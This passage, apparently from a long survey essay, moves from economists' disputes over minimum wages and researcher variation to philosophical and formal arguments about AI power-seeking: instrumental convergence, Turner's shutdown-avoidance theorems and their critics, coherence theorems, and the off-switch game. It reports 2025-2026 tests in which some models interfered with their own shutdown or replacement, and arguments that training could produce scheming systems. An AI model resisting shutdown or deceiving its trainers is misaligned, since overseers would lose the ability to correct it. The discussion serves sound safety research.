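Geide-Stevenson and La Parra Perez also calculate how evenly the answers are spread, on a scale from 0, when everyone answers alike, to 1, when a third choose each answer. The minimum wage question scored 0.83 in 1990 and 1.00, after rounding, in the latest survey. Economists were at first close to consensus because of a simple theory, and thirty years of data have left them about as divided as the scale allows.

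The timing suggests that the research contributed to the decline, since unqualified agreement fell fastest in the 1990s, when economists were arguing about New Jersey. Economists also became less confident in the competitive model. In 1990, 66 per cent agreed, at least with provisos, that it is generally more useful for understanding the US economy than models of imperfect competition. By 2021, only 47 per cent did.

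But each survey questioned different people, and economists' values changed too. The share who think incomes in the United States should be more equal rose from 68 to 86 per cent over the same period. No study of restaurants could establish that value judgement, and economists who hold it may be more willing to believe that minimum wages are harmless.

The question also leaves out how large the minimum wage is. An economist who thinks that a $9 minimum would do no harm and a $20 minimum would do a lot can't give a simple answer. The University of Chicago's business school regularly polls a panel of leading economists and specifies an amount in its questions. In 2013, according to The Nation's *The Score*, 38 of them split over whether a $9 minimum would lead to job losses, and about a quarter couldn't say. FEE, a free-market foundation, cites two later polls about a $15 minimum. In 2015,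 26 per cent agreed that it would "substantially" lower employment. In 2021, 45 per cent agreed that it would lower the employment of low-wage workers in many states, which is easier to accept because it is a weaker claim.

The newest survey, by the Employment Policies Institute, is less useful because the institute asked economists which policies they opposed, not what they thought would happen to jobs. The institute is also the group that supplied payroll records in the New Jersey dispute. In May 2026 it told Fox News, for *Economists warn $30 minimum wage could kill jobs, spike prices*, that nearly three-quarters of the roughly 160 economists surveyed opposed a $15 minimum and 96 per cent opposed proposals above $20.

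Economists disagree about what the published research on minimum wages has found. Neumark and Shirley (2021), in *Myth or Measurement*, thought this more puzzling than the disagreement among the studies. They collected the American studies published since the early 1990s and reported that most found job losses. A count like this gives weak and strong studies equal weight, so people who trust only the newer methods have little reason to change their minds.

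### Does more research bring more agreement?

The Chicago panel is much less divided on most questions. *Views among Economists* (Gordon and Dahl, 2013) analysed the panel's first 80 questions, which 41 economists from seven top departments had answered. Only 6 per cent of the answers contradicted the majority view. Economists who worked at the same university, or had studied at the same one, were no more likely to agree with each other than with the other panellists.

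This measure of consensus is generous because it doesn't count "uncertain" as a contradiction. When the panel was asked whether the Federal Reserve's new policies would raise growth by at least 1 per cent in 2012, 41 per cent were uncertain and 54 per cent disagreed. Gordon and Dahl count that as consensus because nobody agreed. If any answer other than the most common one counts as a deviation, the figure rises from 6 per cent to 30 per cent. A critic in Bet On It's *An Amazing Consensus among Economists* points to a wider survey of economics professors, in which Democratic and Republican voters often gave quite different answers. That survey asked whether the government should do more, so some of the gap probably reflects values.

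Gordon and Dahl also sorted the questions by how much research existed on each. Questions with a large literature had about 23 percentage points fewer uncertain answers and 7 points fewer contradictions than questions nobody had studied. The panel was most divided over whether fracking for natural gas would boost American exports, a question with hardly any literature at the time. This looks like good evidence that research produces agreement, although Gordon and Dahl judged the size of each literature themselves, and researchers may write more about questions they can answer.

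Agreement was linked just as strongly to theory, however. When the answer followed directly from undergraduate price theory, uncertain answers were 25 points less common and contradictions 8 points less common. The minimum wage is an exception to both patterns. In 1976, price theory seemed able to answer the question, and economists agreed on the answer. They now disagree, even though the literature on it is one of the largest in economics.

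The repeated surveys show a similar mixture. Of the 22 statements that appeared in all four surveys from 1990 onwards, two had what Geide-Stevenson and La Parra Perez call strong consensus in 1990 and seven had it by 2021. In 1990, 95 per cent of respondents agreed that tariffs usually reduce general welfare, and that share has hardly changed since. The share who think that fiscal policy can significantly stimulate a weak economy fell from 91 per cent in 1990 to 81 in 2011, then rose to 94. So nearly all economists who argue about the size of the fiscal multiplier accept that fiscal policy can have some effect. Agreement that a large federal deficit harms the economy, however, fell from 86 per cent to 61. Geide-Stevenson and La Parra Perez suspect that new research caused the largest shifts, but they haven't tested this.

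Economists do more research with data than they used to. In 2013 Daniel Hamermesh reported that the share of purely theoretical articles in three leading journals had fallen from 58 per cent in 1983 to 19 per cent in 2011. More recently, Prashant Garg and Thiemo Fetzer used a language model to analyze 44,000 working papers and found that the share of claims based on methods for isolating cause and effect, such as difference-in-differences, rose from about 4 per cent in 1990 to 28 per cent in 2020. The capital theorists of the 1960s argued for a decade without measuring how often reswitching happens, which other economists would be much less likely to accept today.

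### Many teams, one data set

Researchers make many small decisions before they have a result, and other people can reasonably make them differently. In 2021 Nick Huntington-Klein and colleagues took two published studies and had seven economists answer the research question of each from the same raw data. No two ended up with the same sample size, and for one study they disagreed about whether the effect was positive or negative. Their estimates varied three or four times as much as their reported standard errors would suggest. A standard error measures how far an estimate might be off because of chance, but it doesn't account for the researcher's choices.

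Huntington-Klein, Portner and McCarthy (2025), in *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics*, tried to find out which choices matter. They recruited 146 teams to estimate how much a US immigration programme had changed the share of eligible people with full-time jobs. The programme protects from deportation some people who arrived illegally as children. Each team did the task three times, with less freedom each time. The table gives the width of the range containing the middle half of the teams' answers.

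| What the teams had in common | Range of estimated effects | Range of sample sizes |
|---|---|---|
| The question and the source of data | 3.1 percentage points | 295,187 people |
| The research design as well | 4.0 percentage points | 29,144 people |
| Cleaned data as well | 2.4 percentage points | about 0 |

Prescribing the research design did not bring the estimates together, largely because many teams did not follow it exactly. The estimates moved closer only when every team received the same cleaned data. Huntington-Klein and colleagues stress the importance of data cleaning because it includes deciding who counts as eligible and which records to discard. Even with the same people in every team's sample and instructions for analysing them, about three-quarters of the original spread remained in the last round.

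These teams reached different answers to the same question even though they were not defending a position they had held for thirty years, so disagreement alone does not prove bias. The minimum wage dispute is now about similar choices, such as what to divide by and which wages to include. Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez could identify those choices because Cengiz and colleagues had published their data and code.

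## Theorems about whether AI systems will seek power

Economists could check their theories of the minimum wage by counting restaurant workers, but people who worried in 2008 about machines far more capable than any that existed had no comparable data. They reasoned from first principles and concluded that such a machine would probably seek power, whatever goal its designers had given it. Other researchers later turned the argument into theorems, which philosophers have examined closely.

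### The argument in words

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would try to survive, protect their goals, improve themselves and acquire resources, even if nobody had designed them to. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in 2012. He held that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so we can't assume that an intelligent machine will share our goals. But he thought we could predict some of the means it would use, because agents with many different final goals would find the same means useful. This claim is called instrumental convergence. For example, a machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi can calculate more of them if it has more computers and nobody switches it off. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, imagined a machine that turned the whole planet into computers to prove the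 Riemann hypothesis.

Bostrom moved directly from what would be useful to an agent to what the agent would do. The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates these two claims and adds a third:

1. Certain things, such as resources or survival, would help an agent achieve its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
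3. They would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose power.

The first claim is the easiest to believe, but it doesn't imply the second. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* makes a similar point about effort. Gallow would find it useful to be a billionaire, but he isn't trying to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money.

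The second claim doesn't imply the third either. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems with nation-states, which seek power but don't necessarily destroy their competitors, perhaps because they place some value on the welfare of foreigners. Any argument from power-seeking to catastrophe, such as Joseph Carlsmith's well-known six-premise argument, depends on the third claim.

Writers still blur these distinctions. *Institutional AI* (2026), a proposal for governing AI systems, says the instrumental convergence thesis "establishes" that the same means would serve many goals, but the thesis is itself the claim that needs support. Pfleiderer complained of a similar habit in finance.

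### Two thirds of the goals

Most of the theorems build on *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019, revised version published 2021), by Alex Turner and four co-authors. They wanted to answer people who thought that fears of power-seeking machines came from imagining that machines are like us.

Their model has a finite number of states, each a complete description of a situation, like one frame of the video game Pac-Man. At each step the agent takes an action, which determines the next state or the odds of each possible next state. A reward function, which represents the agent's goal, gives every state a number. The agent is optimal, meaning it always acts to collect as much reward as possible. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, so an agent with *γ* close to 1 is very patient.

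Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. To measure the power of a state *s*, they work out the most reward an agent could collect from there under each of many reward functions, and take the average:

power of *s* = (1 − *γ*)/*γ* × average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*(*s*) is the largest total reward the agent can get starting from *s*, with later rewards discounted, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for *s* itself. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent is already in *s* and can't change that reward. The fraction in front stops the result from growing without limit as *γ* approaches 1.

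Suppose that every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. After shutdown, the agent remains in one state forever and collects the same reward *r* at every step. Then *V* is *r*/(1 − *γ*), and the formula reduces to *r*, which is ½ on average. If the agent is instead in a room with two states and can stay in whichever it prefers, it gets the larger of two random numbers, which is ⅔ on average. With *n* states to choose from, the average is *n*/(*n* + 1), so an agent with more states to choose from has more power.

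The theorems go beyond that definition and concern what an agent will do. Suppose an agent cares only about its long-run average reward and must choose between shutting down and entering the room for good. It will go wherever the highest of the three rewards is. If the rewards are 1, 2 and 3, they can be arranged in six ways.

| Shutdown | Room, first state | Room, second state | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
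| 3 | 1 | 2 | Shutdown |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Shutdown |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Room |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Room |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Room |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Room |

To determine whether "most" reward functions favour an action, Turner and colleagues take any reward function, rearrange its rewards among the states in every possible way, and count how many arrangements favour each action. In this example, two thirds of the arrangements favour the room.

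The proof takes an arrangement of rewards that favours shutdown and swaps the rewards of shutdown and the room's first state. The highest reward is now in the room, so the new arrangement favours the room. In the table, this turns the first two rows into the third and fourth. The swap never turns two different arrangements into the same one, so at least as many arrangements favour the room as favour shutdown. Turner and colleagues proved only this result, that at least half of arrangements favour staying on. Swapping the rewards of shutdown and the room's second state gives the last two rows, which raises the minimum to two thirds. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli used several such swaps in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). With *n* suitable swaps, the share of arrangements that favour staying on is at least *n*/(*n* + 1). They suggest that perhaps only one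 reward function in a million would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

Turner gives more accessible examples in a blog post, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*. In one position in noughts and crosses, every move but one ends the game at once, and the remaining move leaves five endings open. If the final positions have random rewards, that move is best for a patient agent half the time, and each of the others is best a tenth of the time. In another example, the agent can take some candy now, or wait and then choose between chocolate and a hug. If the agent is patient, waiting is better for two thirds of goals. If it cares only about the next step, it is equally likely to prefer taking the candy or waiting.

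Optimal agents don't always seek power. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which one path leads to three final states and the other to only two of them. The first path gives more power (¾ against ⅔), but it is a detour for any agent that doesn't want the state only that path reaches, so it is the better path for only a third of goals. The theorems therefore need conditions on the environment. The most useful condition is a fork where one branch offers everything the other does, apart from a relabelling of the states, and the agent can't go back.

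Turner and colleagues wrote that they had not proved that superintelligent machines would seek power, since real systems rarely act optimally and rarely observe everything relevant. They also noted that some arrangements of rewards are more likely than others, because designers try to choose good ones. But they went beyond their theorems by conjecturing that patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of everyone else.

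### Dreamland

Thorstad accepts the mathematics but raises three objections to what people conclude from it. The first is that the theorems support the wrong premise of the catastrophe argument. They concern whether an agent would avoid shutdown, which matters mainly as an answer to people who say we could just switch a dangerous machine off. They don't show that the machine would be dangerous to begin with. An agent seeks power in Turner's sense when it puts itself in a better position to achieve its goals, and those goals might be to benefit humanity or save the whales.

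Thorstad is right about the third claim, since nothing in the model represents humanity. But he makes shutdown avoidance sound less important than it is. If a machine resists shutdown, its operators can't correct its other faults, even if it isn't trying to rule the world.

In a second objection, Thorstad uses the same kind of count but replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a set of harmless states that the agent can move among freely but never leave. In each state the agent does something like counting sheep. If Dreamland has three states and the room still has two, the highest of the five rewards is in Dreamland in three fifths of the arrangements. If Dreamland has 98 states, the highest reward is there in 98 per cent of them. Turner's reasoning would then imply that most agents want to go to Dreamland and stay there, so engineers could remove the danger by offering it to them.

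A defender can reply that a sophisticated agent would see that all the states in Dreamland are much the same and value them about equally. Thorstad sympathizes with this reply but points out that a defender who makes it gives up the counting argument. If 98 states can be worth no more to the agent than one, we can't infer that it will avoid shutdown just because shutdown is one state among many.

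Dreamland shows that the share of goals favouring an outcome depends on how finely the modeller divides up the world. If the modeller treats shutdown as one state and every position of every chair in the room as a separate state, nearly all goals favour the room over shutdown. The theorem holds for either description but doesn't determine which to use. Whitfill and Wu's answer about AI research similarly depended on the units of *K*.

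The third objection is that an agent acts on the goals it has, not on rearrangements of them. The number of rearrangements matters only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them. For example, Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values he puts on those two outcomes would make him a robber, but he doesn't think he came close to being one. If he could also blackmail or murder her, many more rearrangements would favour crime, but he would be no more likely to commit a crime.

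The example doesn't show that AI systems are safe. It works because we already know that most people learn not to rob old ladies. The two sides disagree about whether training gives a machine comparable values, and whether those values hold in situations it has never encountered. But Thorstad is right that the count can't answer these questions, because Turner's model doesn't include learning.

### How much follows if we know nothing about an agent's goals?

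Gallow, who does not use Turner's reward functions, imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are randomly sampled from all possible desires, and asks what we could predict about her choices. For any two acts with different expected consequences, infinitely many desires favour each one. He therefore looks for *biases*, meaning acts that Sia has more than a 1/*n* chance of choosing when she has *n* options.

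Gallow finds that Sia would be biased towards leaving less to chance, keeping her present desires, and choosing acts that give her more choices later. He finds no bias towards survival, resources, new technology or improving her own mind. If all she wants is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to acquire resources would only make you wait longer. Gallow explained in reply to a reader that she might also have desires about a world without her in it, because people can want to die and he assumes that Sia could too.

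Even the bias towards keeping one's desires is disputed. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that an agent that abandons a goal isn't irrational, because once it has done so, it no longer has a goal that it is failing to pursue.

Turner and colleagues proved something close to the bias towards more choices later. Gallow disagrees with them about what to call it, since having more choices isn't the same as having power in any ordinary sense. Thorstad reports that Gallow also argues that disempowering humans could reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer others to deal with.

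In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, another philosopher, Tarsney (2025), responds to Gallow and to an earlier paper by Thorstad, *What power seeking theorems do not show*, and tries to preserve what was right in the original idea. Turner's theorems assume that an agent adds up rewards from one moment to the next, while Tarsney allows any goal that ranks final outcomes. His agent faces a tree of choices and chance events and maximizes expected utility, an assumption that philosophers also dispute. Its utility function is random, meaning that each outcome is equally likely to be its favourite, no utility function is ruled out in advance, and the agent almost certainly cares about something.

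Tarsney treats a position as giving an agent more power if it offers a wider range of prospects, where a prospect is a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes. He gives four precise definitions of "wider" and proves a result about each.

| The stronger position offers | When choosing between the two, a random agent |
|---|---|
| Every prospect the weaker one does, and more | Is more likely to choose the stronger |
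| Every prospect the weaker one does, with room to improve on each in any direction | Almost certainly chooses the stronger |
| The same as the first row, once we relabel the outcomes | Is at least as likely to choose the stronger |
| The same as the second row, once we relabel the outcomes | Is more likely to choose the stronger |

These results cover several items on Bostrom's list. Survival, for example, gives an agent more power in the first sense, because a dead agent has only one prospect left, and it could presumably have had the same one by staying alive and doing nothing. This is consistent with Gallow, because if Sia cares about whether she exists, doing nothing is a different outcome from being dead, and Tarsney's reasoning no longer applies.

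The first two definitions also avoid the Dreamland objection. They rank one position above another only if it offers everything the other does, and neither Dreamland nor the room does, because they lead to different outcomes. Real choices rarely meet that condition either, since nearly every option closes off something else. Relabelling lets Tarsney compare more positions, but the Dreamland objection then applies again.

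Relabelling also explains the weaker result in the third row. Suppose one action gives chances of ½, ⅓ and ⅙ for outcomes A, B and C. A second action lets the agent choose between two prospects, one with chances of ⅓, ½ and ⅙ and the other with chances of ⅙, ⅔ and ⅙. The second action offers more choice, and its first prospect is the same as the first action's with the labels A and B swapped. But an agent that prefers A to B will take the first action, and one that prefers B to A will take the second. A random agent is equally likely to have either preference, so it has no tendency to take the action with more choice.

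Tarsney then proves that no definition of power can do everything its defenders want. Suppose there are three possible outcomes and an agent can have one of two abilities. The first lets it rule out one outcome, leaving the others with a chance of ½ each. The second lets it raise the chance of one outcome to ⅗, leaving the others with ⅕ each. Which ability gives it more power?

An agent that is easy to please, with utilities of 1, 1 and 0, prefers to rule out the bad outcome, which gives it an expected utility of 1 instead of ⅘. An agent that is hard to please, with utilities of 1, 0 and 0, prefers to raise the chance of the good outcome, which gives it ⅗ instead of ½. We can't say which ability a random agent would choose without knowing which kind of agent is more common. So any measure that ranks every pair of positions will sometimes fail to predict what agents do. This proof is useful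 because it gives researchers a reason to stop looking for such a measure and find out more about the agents.

The results are more informative about an agent that could gain almost complete control. Being able to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty would suit almost any goal, so the agent might accept a considerable risk to gain that ability. For example, if a successful bid for power would raise its expected utility from 0.5 to 0.9 and a failed one would lower it to 0, the agent should try as long as the chance of failure is below four ninths. An agent with less to gain should accept less risk. Tarsney therefore thinks we may learn rather little from instrumental convergence about AI systems in a world with many powerful rivals, where none can hope for complete control.

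Power in Tarsney's sense doesn't have to come at anyone's expense. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could decide the toppings by speaking up, so each has absolute power over the pizza. People have reason to fight over power when they want different things and won't defer. Tarsney leaves to others the question of when an agent would have reason to disempower its rivals. He also doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems are anything like random.

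### Training and the goals it produces

Nobody builds an AI system by choosing its goal at random. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) tried to show that the theorems matter anyway. Training tests an agent's goal only in the situations that come up during training. In a game called CoinRun, for example, agents learned to reach a coin that was always at the end of the level. "Get the coin" and "get to the end" fit that experience equally well. When researchers moved the coin, the agents ignored it and ran to the end.

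Krakovna and Kramar consider every goal that would have produced the same behaviour in training, and suppose the agent then reaches a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. The rewards of states it has never visited had no effect on its training, so we can swap them and still have a goal that fits. Turner's proof therefore applies to these goals. If there are *n* states the agent could keep returning to, and it is patient enough, avoiding shutdown is better under at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals. With two such states, the bound is again two thirds.

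Krakovna and Kramar answer the complaint that Turner's model leaves out training, but only by assuming that training picks at random among all the goals consistent with it. They list this as a simplifying assumption, along with two others: that the agent learns a goal at all, and that it can't return from the new situation to any state it saw in training. The dispute therefore shifts from whether goals are random to whether an agent's values in unfamiliar situations are random.

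There is good reason to doubt that they are, and Turner himself has publicized it. *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (Turner, 2024) attacks a related argument, that training will probably produce AI systems that scheme against us because more of the possible goals belong to schemers. Turner quotes other critics who compare this with teaching a neural network to add numbers of up to four digits. In one experiment, the network trained on only 992 of the 100 million possible pairs of numbers. Nearly every function that gets those 992 sums right gets most of the others wrong. If training picked at random among these functions, the network would almost certainly fail on new sums, but real networks learn to add. Training evidently favours some functions heavily over others, and we can't tell which by counting them.

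The same objection applies to Krakovna and Kramar's count of goals. The count doesn't show that trained systems will accept shutdown, because training might favour the dangerous goals. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that it could. A system with an unwanted goal might behave well during training because it expects its supervisors to penalize anything else. The high rewards it earned would then reinforce the unwanted goal. This argument describes how training could produce power-seeking, so it doesn't depend on a count of goals. But it assumes that the system already has an unwanted goal and understands its situation.

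Turner has criticized his own theorems more strongly than most of his critics have. In May 2023 he added a note to his blog post, calling it correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". He had come to think that the theorems encourage a mistaken picture of reward as the thing an agent is trying to get, whereas in training it mostly controls how strongly each experience changes the network. When his paper with Tadepalli came out, he hoped it might apply to real systems, because it doesn't require an agent to be optimal. It covers any agent whose choice we can redirect by rearranging its goals, even one that seeks the lowest reward. (In the table above, such an agent also enters the room in two thirds of the arrangements.) But in his 2024 memo he called himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments", citing both papers, and wrote that he had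 misdirected thousands of hours into proving theorems about power.

He still worries that people will deliberately turn AI models into agents and give them large projects, and that governments will misuse AI. But he no longer thinks the theorems are evidence about what training will produce.

Turner had a lot to lose by saying this, as Samuelson did when he conceded that reswitching was possible. But Samuelson gave up a claim because someone found an error in a proof, while Turner changed his mind about how well the model represents machine learning. Nobody found an error in Turner's proofs, and he still thinks they are correct.

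### From theorems to tests

By the time Thorstad's paper appeared, researchers had real systems to examine, and he mentions a small test of his own. He told GPT-4o, by then an old model, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is some evidence that language models don't interpret instructions as literally as the machines in the older arguments. But an answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what a model would do if it had a task to finish and a way to cheat.

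Other researchers staged such situations in 2025 and 2026. They typically gave a model a task and some control over a computer, then let it discover that being shut down or replaced would prevent it from finishing. Some models sometimes interfered with the shutdown or replacement, and how often depended on the model and the exact instructions. These results bear on Thorstad's second claim, about what agents will pursue, because they show that a system can resist shutdown even if no one built in an instinct to survive.

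The tests don't confirm the theorems, because a model might resist shutdown for reasons unrelated to how many goals favour survival. Training may have rewarded it for finishing tasks by any means, or it may be imitating machines in stories. Researchers can try to separate these explanations by changing the instructions or the training and testing again, but they can't vary a count of possible goals in the same way, because nobody knows how to list the goals a network might have learned.

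The theorems settled the question Turner and colleagues started with, at least for idealized agents. An agent doesn't need human instincts to have a reason to avoid shutdown, and Thorstad finds it unsurprising that AI systems would seek power in Turner's sense. The theorems also helped narrow the dispute over the first claim by letting Gallow and Tarsney specify which means are useful to a random agent and under what conditions. The dispute over the second claim has moved to how training shapes goals, where experiments can help. The theorems have changed the dispute over the third claim very little. Tests can show how far a model will go in a staged situation, but nobody can safely test whether a much more capable system would disempower humanity.

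## Coherence theorems and the off-switch game

Most of the power-seeking theorems assume that an agent maximizes something, such as reward or expected utility. For about fifteen years, many alignment researchers thought that "coherence theorems" justified that assumption. They took these theorems to show that an agent will throw away things it values unless it maximizes expected utility.

### Paying to go in circles

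Omohundro illustrated the idea with someone who prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland. As Arbital's *Coherence theorems* retells it, this person will waste a lot of money on taxis. Suppose she starts in San Jose with $100 and each ride costs $20. She pays to go to San Francisco, then to Oakland, then back to San Jose. She ends up where she began, with $40 left, and she still wants to go to San Francisco.

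Philosophers call this a money pump. The passenger has followed a *dominated* strategy, meaning that another one (here, staying at home) would have been better in some way she cares about and worse in none. Nobody could do this to her if she ranked the three cities consistently.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, extended this reasoning from cities to gambles in Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). He holds that a family of theorems all point to the conclusion that an agent that avoids dominated strategies must weight outcomes by their probabilities and choose the option with the highest expected utility. Since a very capable machine presumably wouldn't waste resources in ways humans could spot, Yudkowsky inferred that it would look to us like an expected utility maximizer, whatever was going on inside it. Many writers added that such a machine would probably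 seek power and resist being switched off.

### Any behaviour maximizes something

In 2018 Rohin Shah, then at Berkeley, disputed the inference that an agent that maximizes utility must pursue goals. A robot that only twitches, for example, maximizes a utility function that gives it 1 point whenever it twitches and 0 whenever it does anything else. We can write a similar function for any agent by awarding a point for doing whatever that agent would do in its situation. So if we know only that a machine maximizes some utility function, we can't tell whether it will gather resources or just twitch.

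The trick also works for the taxi passenger. If she likes the tour, she has bought three rides that she enjoyed. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) makes the same point about people who pay an airline to fly them somewhere and back, and don't feel exploited when they end up where they started. A money pump therefore works only under some assumption about what the agent cares about. The passenger has wasted her money if she cares only about which city she is in, but perhaps not if she cares about the whole journey.

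Few people disputed Shah's logic. Ronny Fernandez's reply, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, calls the argument "technically sound" but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Other defenders replied that developers train AI systems on results, so training would remove any preference for going round in circles. That is a good reason to expect machines with goals, and Shah himself thinks people will probably build them. But the reason comes from training, and it would be just as strong if nobody had proved a coherence theorem. The dispute moved to what training makes AI systems care about, as the argument over Turner's theorems eventually did.

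### Are there any coherence theorems?

Writing as EJT, in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley made a more basic objection. He looked up the theorems that people cite and reported that none of them says what people cite it for. The best known is by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They proved that an agent acts as if it maximizes expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms:

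- *Completeness*: given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
- *Independence*: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a chance of A to the same chance of B, whatever it gets otherwise.
- *Continuity*: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when the risk of C is small enough, and refuse when the risk is large enough.

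The theorem doesn't refer to dominated strategies, so it can't show that an agent who breaks an axiom will lose anything. Other results on Thornley's list do involve sure losses, but they restrict only an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest, since it connects undominated strategies with expected utility, but it assumes completeness and transitivity.

Someone who wants the stronger conclusion therefore needs a money pump for each axiom, and Thornley argues that there is no good one for completeness. Suppose you can't choose between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album. If you were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you choose it. It probably wouldn't, and in that case you have what he calls a preferential gap. An agent with such gaps violates the completeness axiom and can't be an expected utility maximizer.

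Suppose you have the egg and a dollar, and an exploiter offers you the album for both. You accept, since you don't prefer what you have. Then he offers you the egg, without the dollar, for the album. If you accept again, you have lost a dollar for nothing. Thornley suggests avoiding this by never choosing anything you like less than an option you have already turned down. You turned down the egg with a dollar, so you refuse the egg alone and keep the album.

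Following this rule never forces you to act against your preferences, provided that your strict preferences are transitive and you know which trades are coming. Suppose you give up A and then have to choose between B and C, and the rule forbids B because you like it less than A. The rule would make you act against your preferences only if you liked C less than B. But then, by transitivity, you would like both B and C less than A, and you would have foreseen the choice and kept A.

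### The replies to Thornley

Many of the first replies were about the title's use of the term "coherence theorem." One commenter said you might as well write that there are no impossibility theorems about voting, since their assumptions don't always hold. Thornley answered that people could use the term however they liked, as long as they stopped saying that someone had proved the claim about dominated strategies.

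Yudkowsky replied that he could supply the missing theorem. He argued that an agent with no preference between two goods shouldn't object when he swaps them, so he would swap them in whichever direction completed the money pump. Thornley said that an agent following his rule would object. Yudkowsky then asked for a concrete example of an agent that is incoherent but not dominated. Another commenter offered one that compares baskets of fruit. This agent likes one basket at least as much as another only if the first has at least as many apples and at least as many bananas. It follows Thornley's rule, and nobody in the exchange showed how to take money from it.

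The main disagreement is over whether an agent's past should affect what it chooses now. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has a stronger money pump for completeness, but it relies on the principle that only the options an agent can still reach should matter. Thornley points out that Gustafsson wants to show what rationality requires, whereas the argument about AI is a prediction. That prediction holds only if machines really do ignore the options they turned down earlier, and a machine that keeps track of those options protects itself from exploitation.

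The discussion also changed parts of Thornley's position. Suppose you turn down $50 for a lottery ticket that will probably win $1,000, and the ticket loses. Under his original rule, you would then have to refuse an offer of $49 because you had turned down $50. He agreed that this was wrong and restricted the rule to cases where no uncertainty has been resolved since the earlier choice. He also became less sure that we should assume machines know in advance which trades they will be offered. Without that assumption, some intransitive preferences are vulnerable to a money pump, so he accepted that advanced machines might have transitive preferences.

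A harder objection is that an agent that keeps acting on its past choices will look more and more like one with complete preferences. After picking the album over the egg plus a dollar, it will always turn down the egg alone, as if it had ranked the album above the egg. After enough choices, an observer might not be able to tell it from a maximizer. Thornley called this objection and a related one "great points" and said he was still working out his view.

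Whether machines have gaps in their preferences may matter less than it seems. A commenter conjectured that an agent with transitive but incomplete preferences behaves as if it had several utility functions and preferred A to B only when A ranked higher on all of them. Thornley knew of a published theorem that shows roughly this. If gaining power ranks higher on every one of those functions, the agent prefers it despite its gaps, so gaps would make a machine safer only if they applied to the right choices.

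Adam Bales, another philosopher, examines the whole argument in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2025). Harris summarizes the argument as three claims: AI will avoid exploitation, avoiding exploitation means maximizing expected utility, and we can predict the behaviour of agents that do so. Bales rejects all three. His counterexample to the second is a machine that will pay a penny to avoid any risk of some disaster, whether the risk is one in ten or one in a billion. The machine breaks the continuity axiom but doesn't face a sure loss, because it gets a lower risk for its penny. Bales accepts that there are money pumps for the other three axioms, including completeness, so he and Thornley agree that the argument fails but disagree about where.

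The critics have had some effect. Tarsney, for example, cites Thornley and Bales when he says he is sceptical of the arguments from sure losses. Yudkowsky conceded nothing in his exchange with Thornley. Still, the two could now disagree about a fairly specific question, whether a capable machine would have preferential gaps and remember what it had turned down.

Thornley has since proposed building AI systems with such gaps in their preferences on purpose. A machine that had no preference between an earlier and a later shutdown wouldn't give anything up to prevent either.

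### A robot that isn't sure what we want

An earlier and better-known proposal keeps expected utility maximization but makes the machine uncertain about what it should maximize. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and three colleagues at Berkeley, including Stuart Russell, describes a robot considering an action. The robot can act at once and disable its off switch, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, a human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot's goal is to do what the human wants, but only the human knows how good the action would be.

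Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, while being switched off is worth 0. If it acts at once, its expected utility is 6 − 4 = 2. If it waits and the human never makes a mistake, the human will allow the action when it is good and switch the robot off when it is bad, so the expected utility is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot should therefore wait and not disable its off switch.

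If the human is always right, waiting is never worse for the robot than acting or switching itself off, whatever the payoffs, because the human keeps the good outcomes and replaces the bad ones with 0. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be good or bad. A robot that is certain of the action's value gains nothing by waiting, and loses if there is any chance that the human will stop a good action. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that designers should give machines a suitable amount of uncertainty about their goals.

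Real people make mistakes. Let *e* be the probability that the human makes the wrong decision, and assume it is the same for good and bad actions.

| The action is really | Human decides correctly | Human makes a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Robot acts: +10 | Robot is switched off: 0 |
| Bad | Robot is switched off: 0 | Robot acts: −10 |

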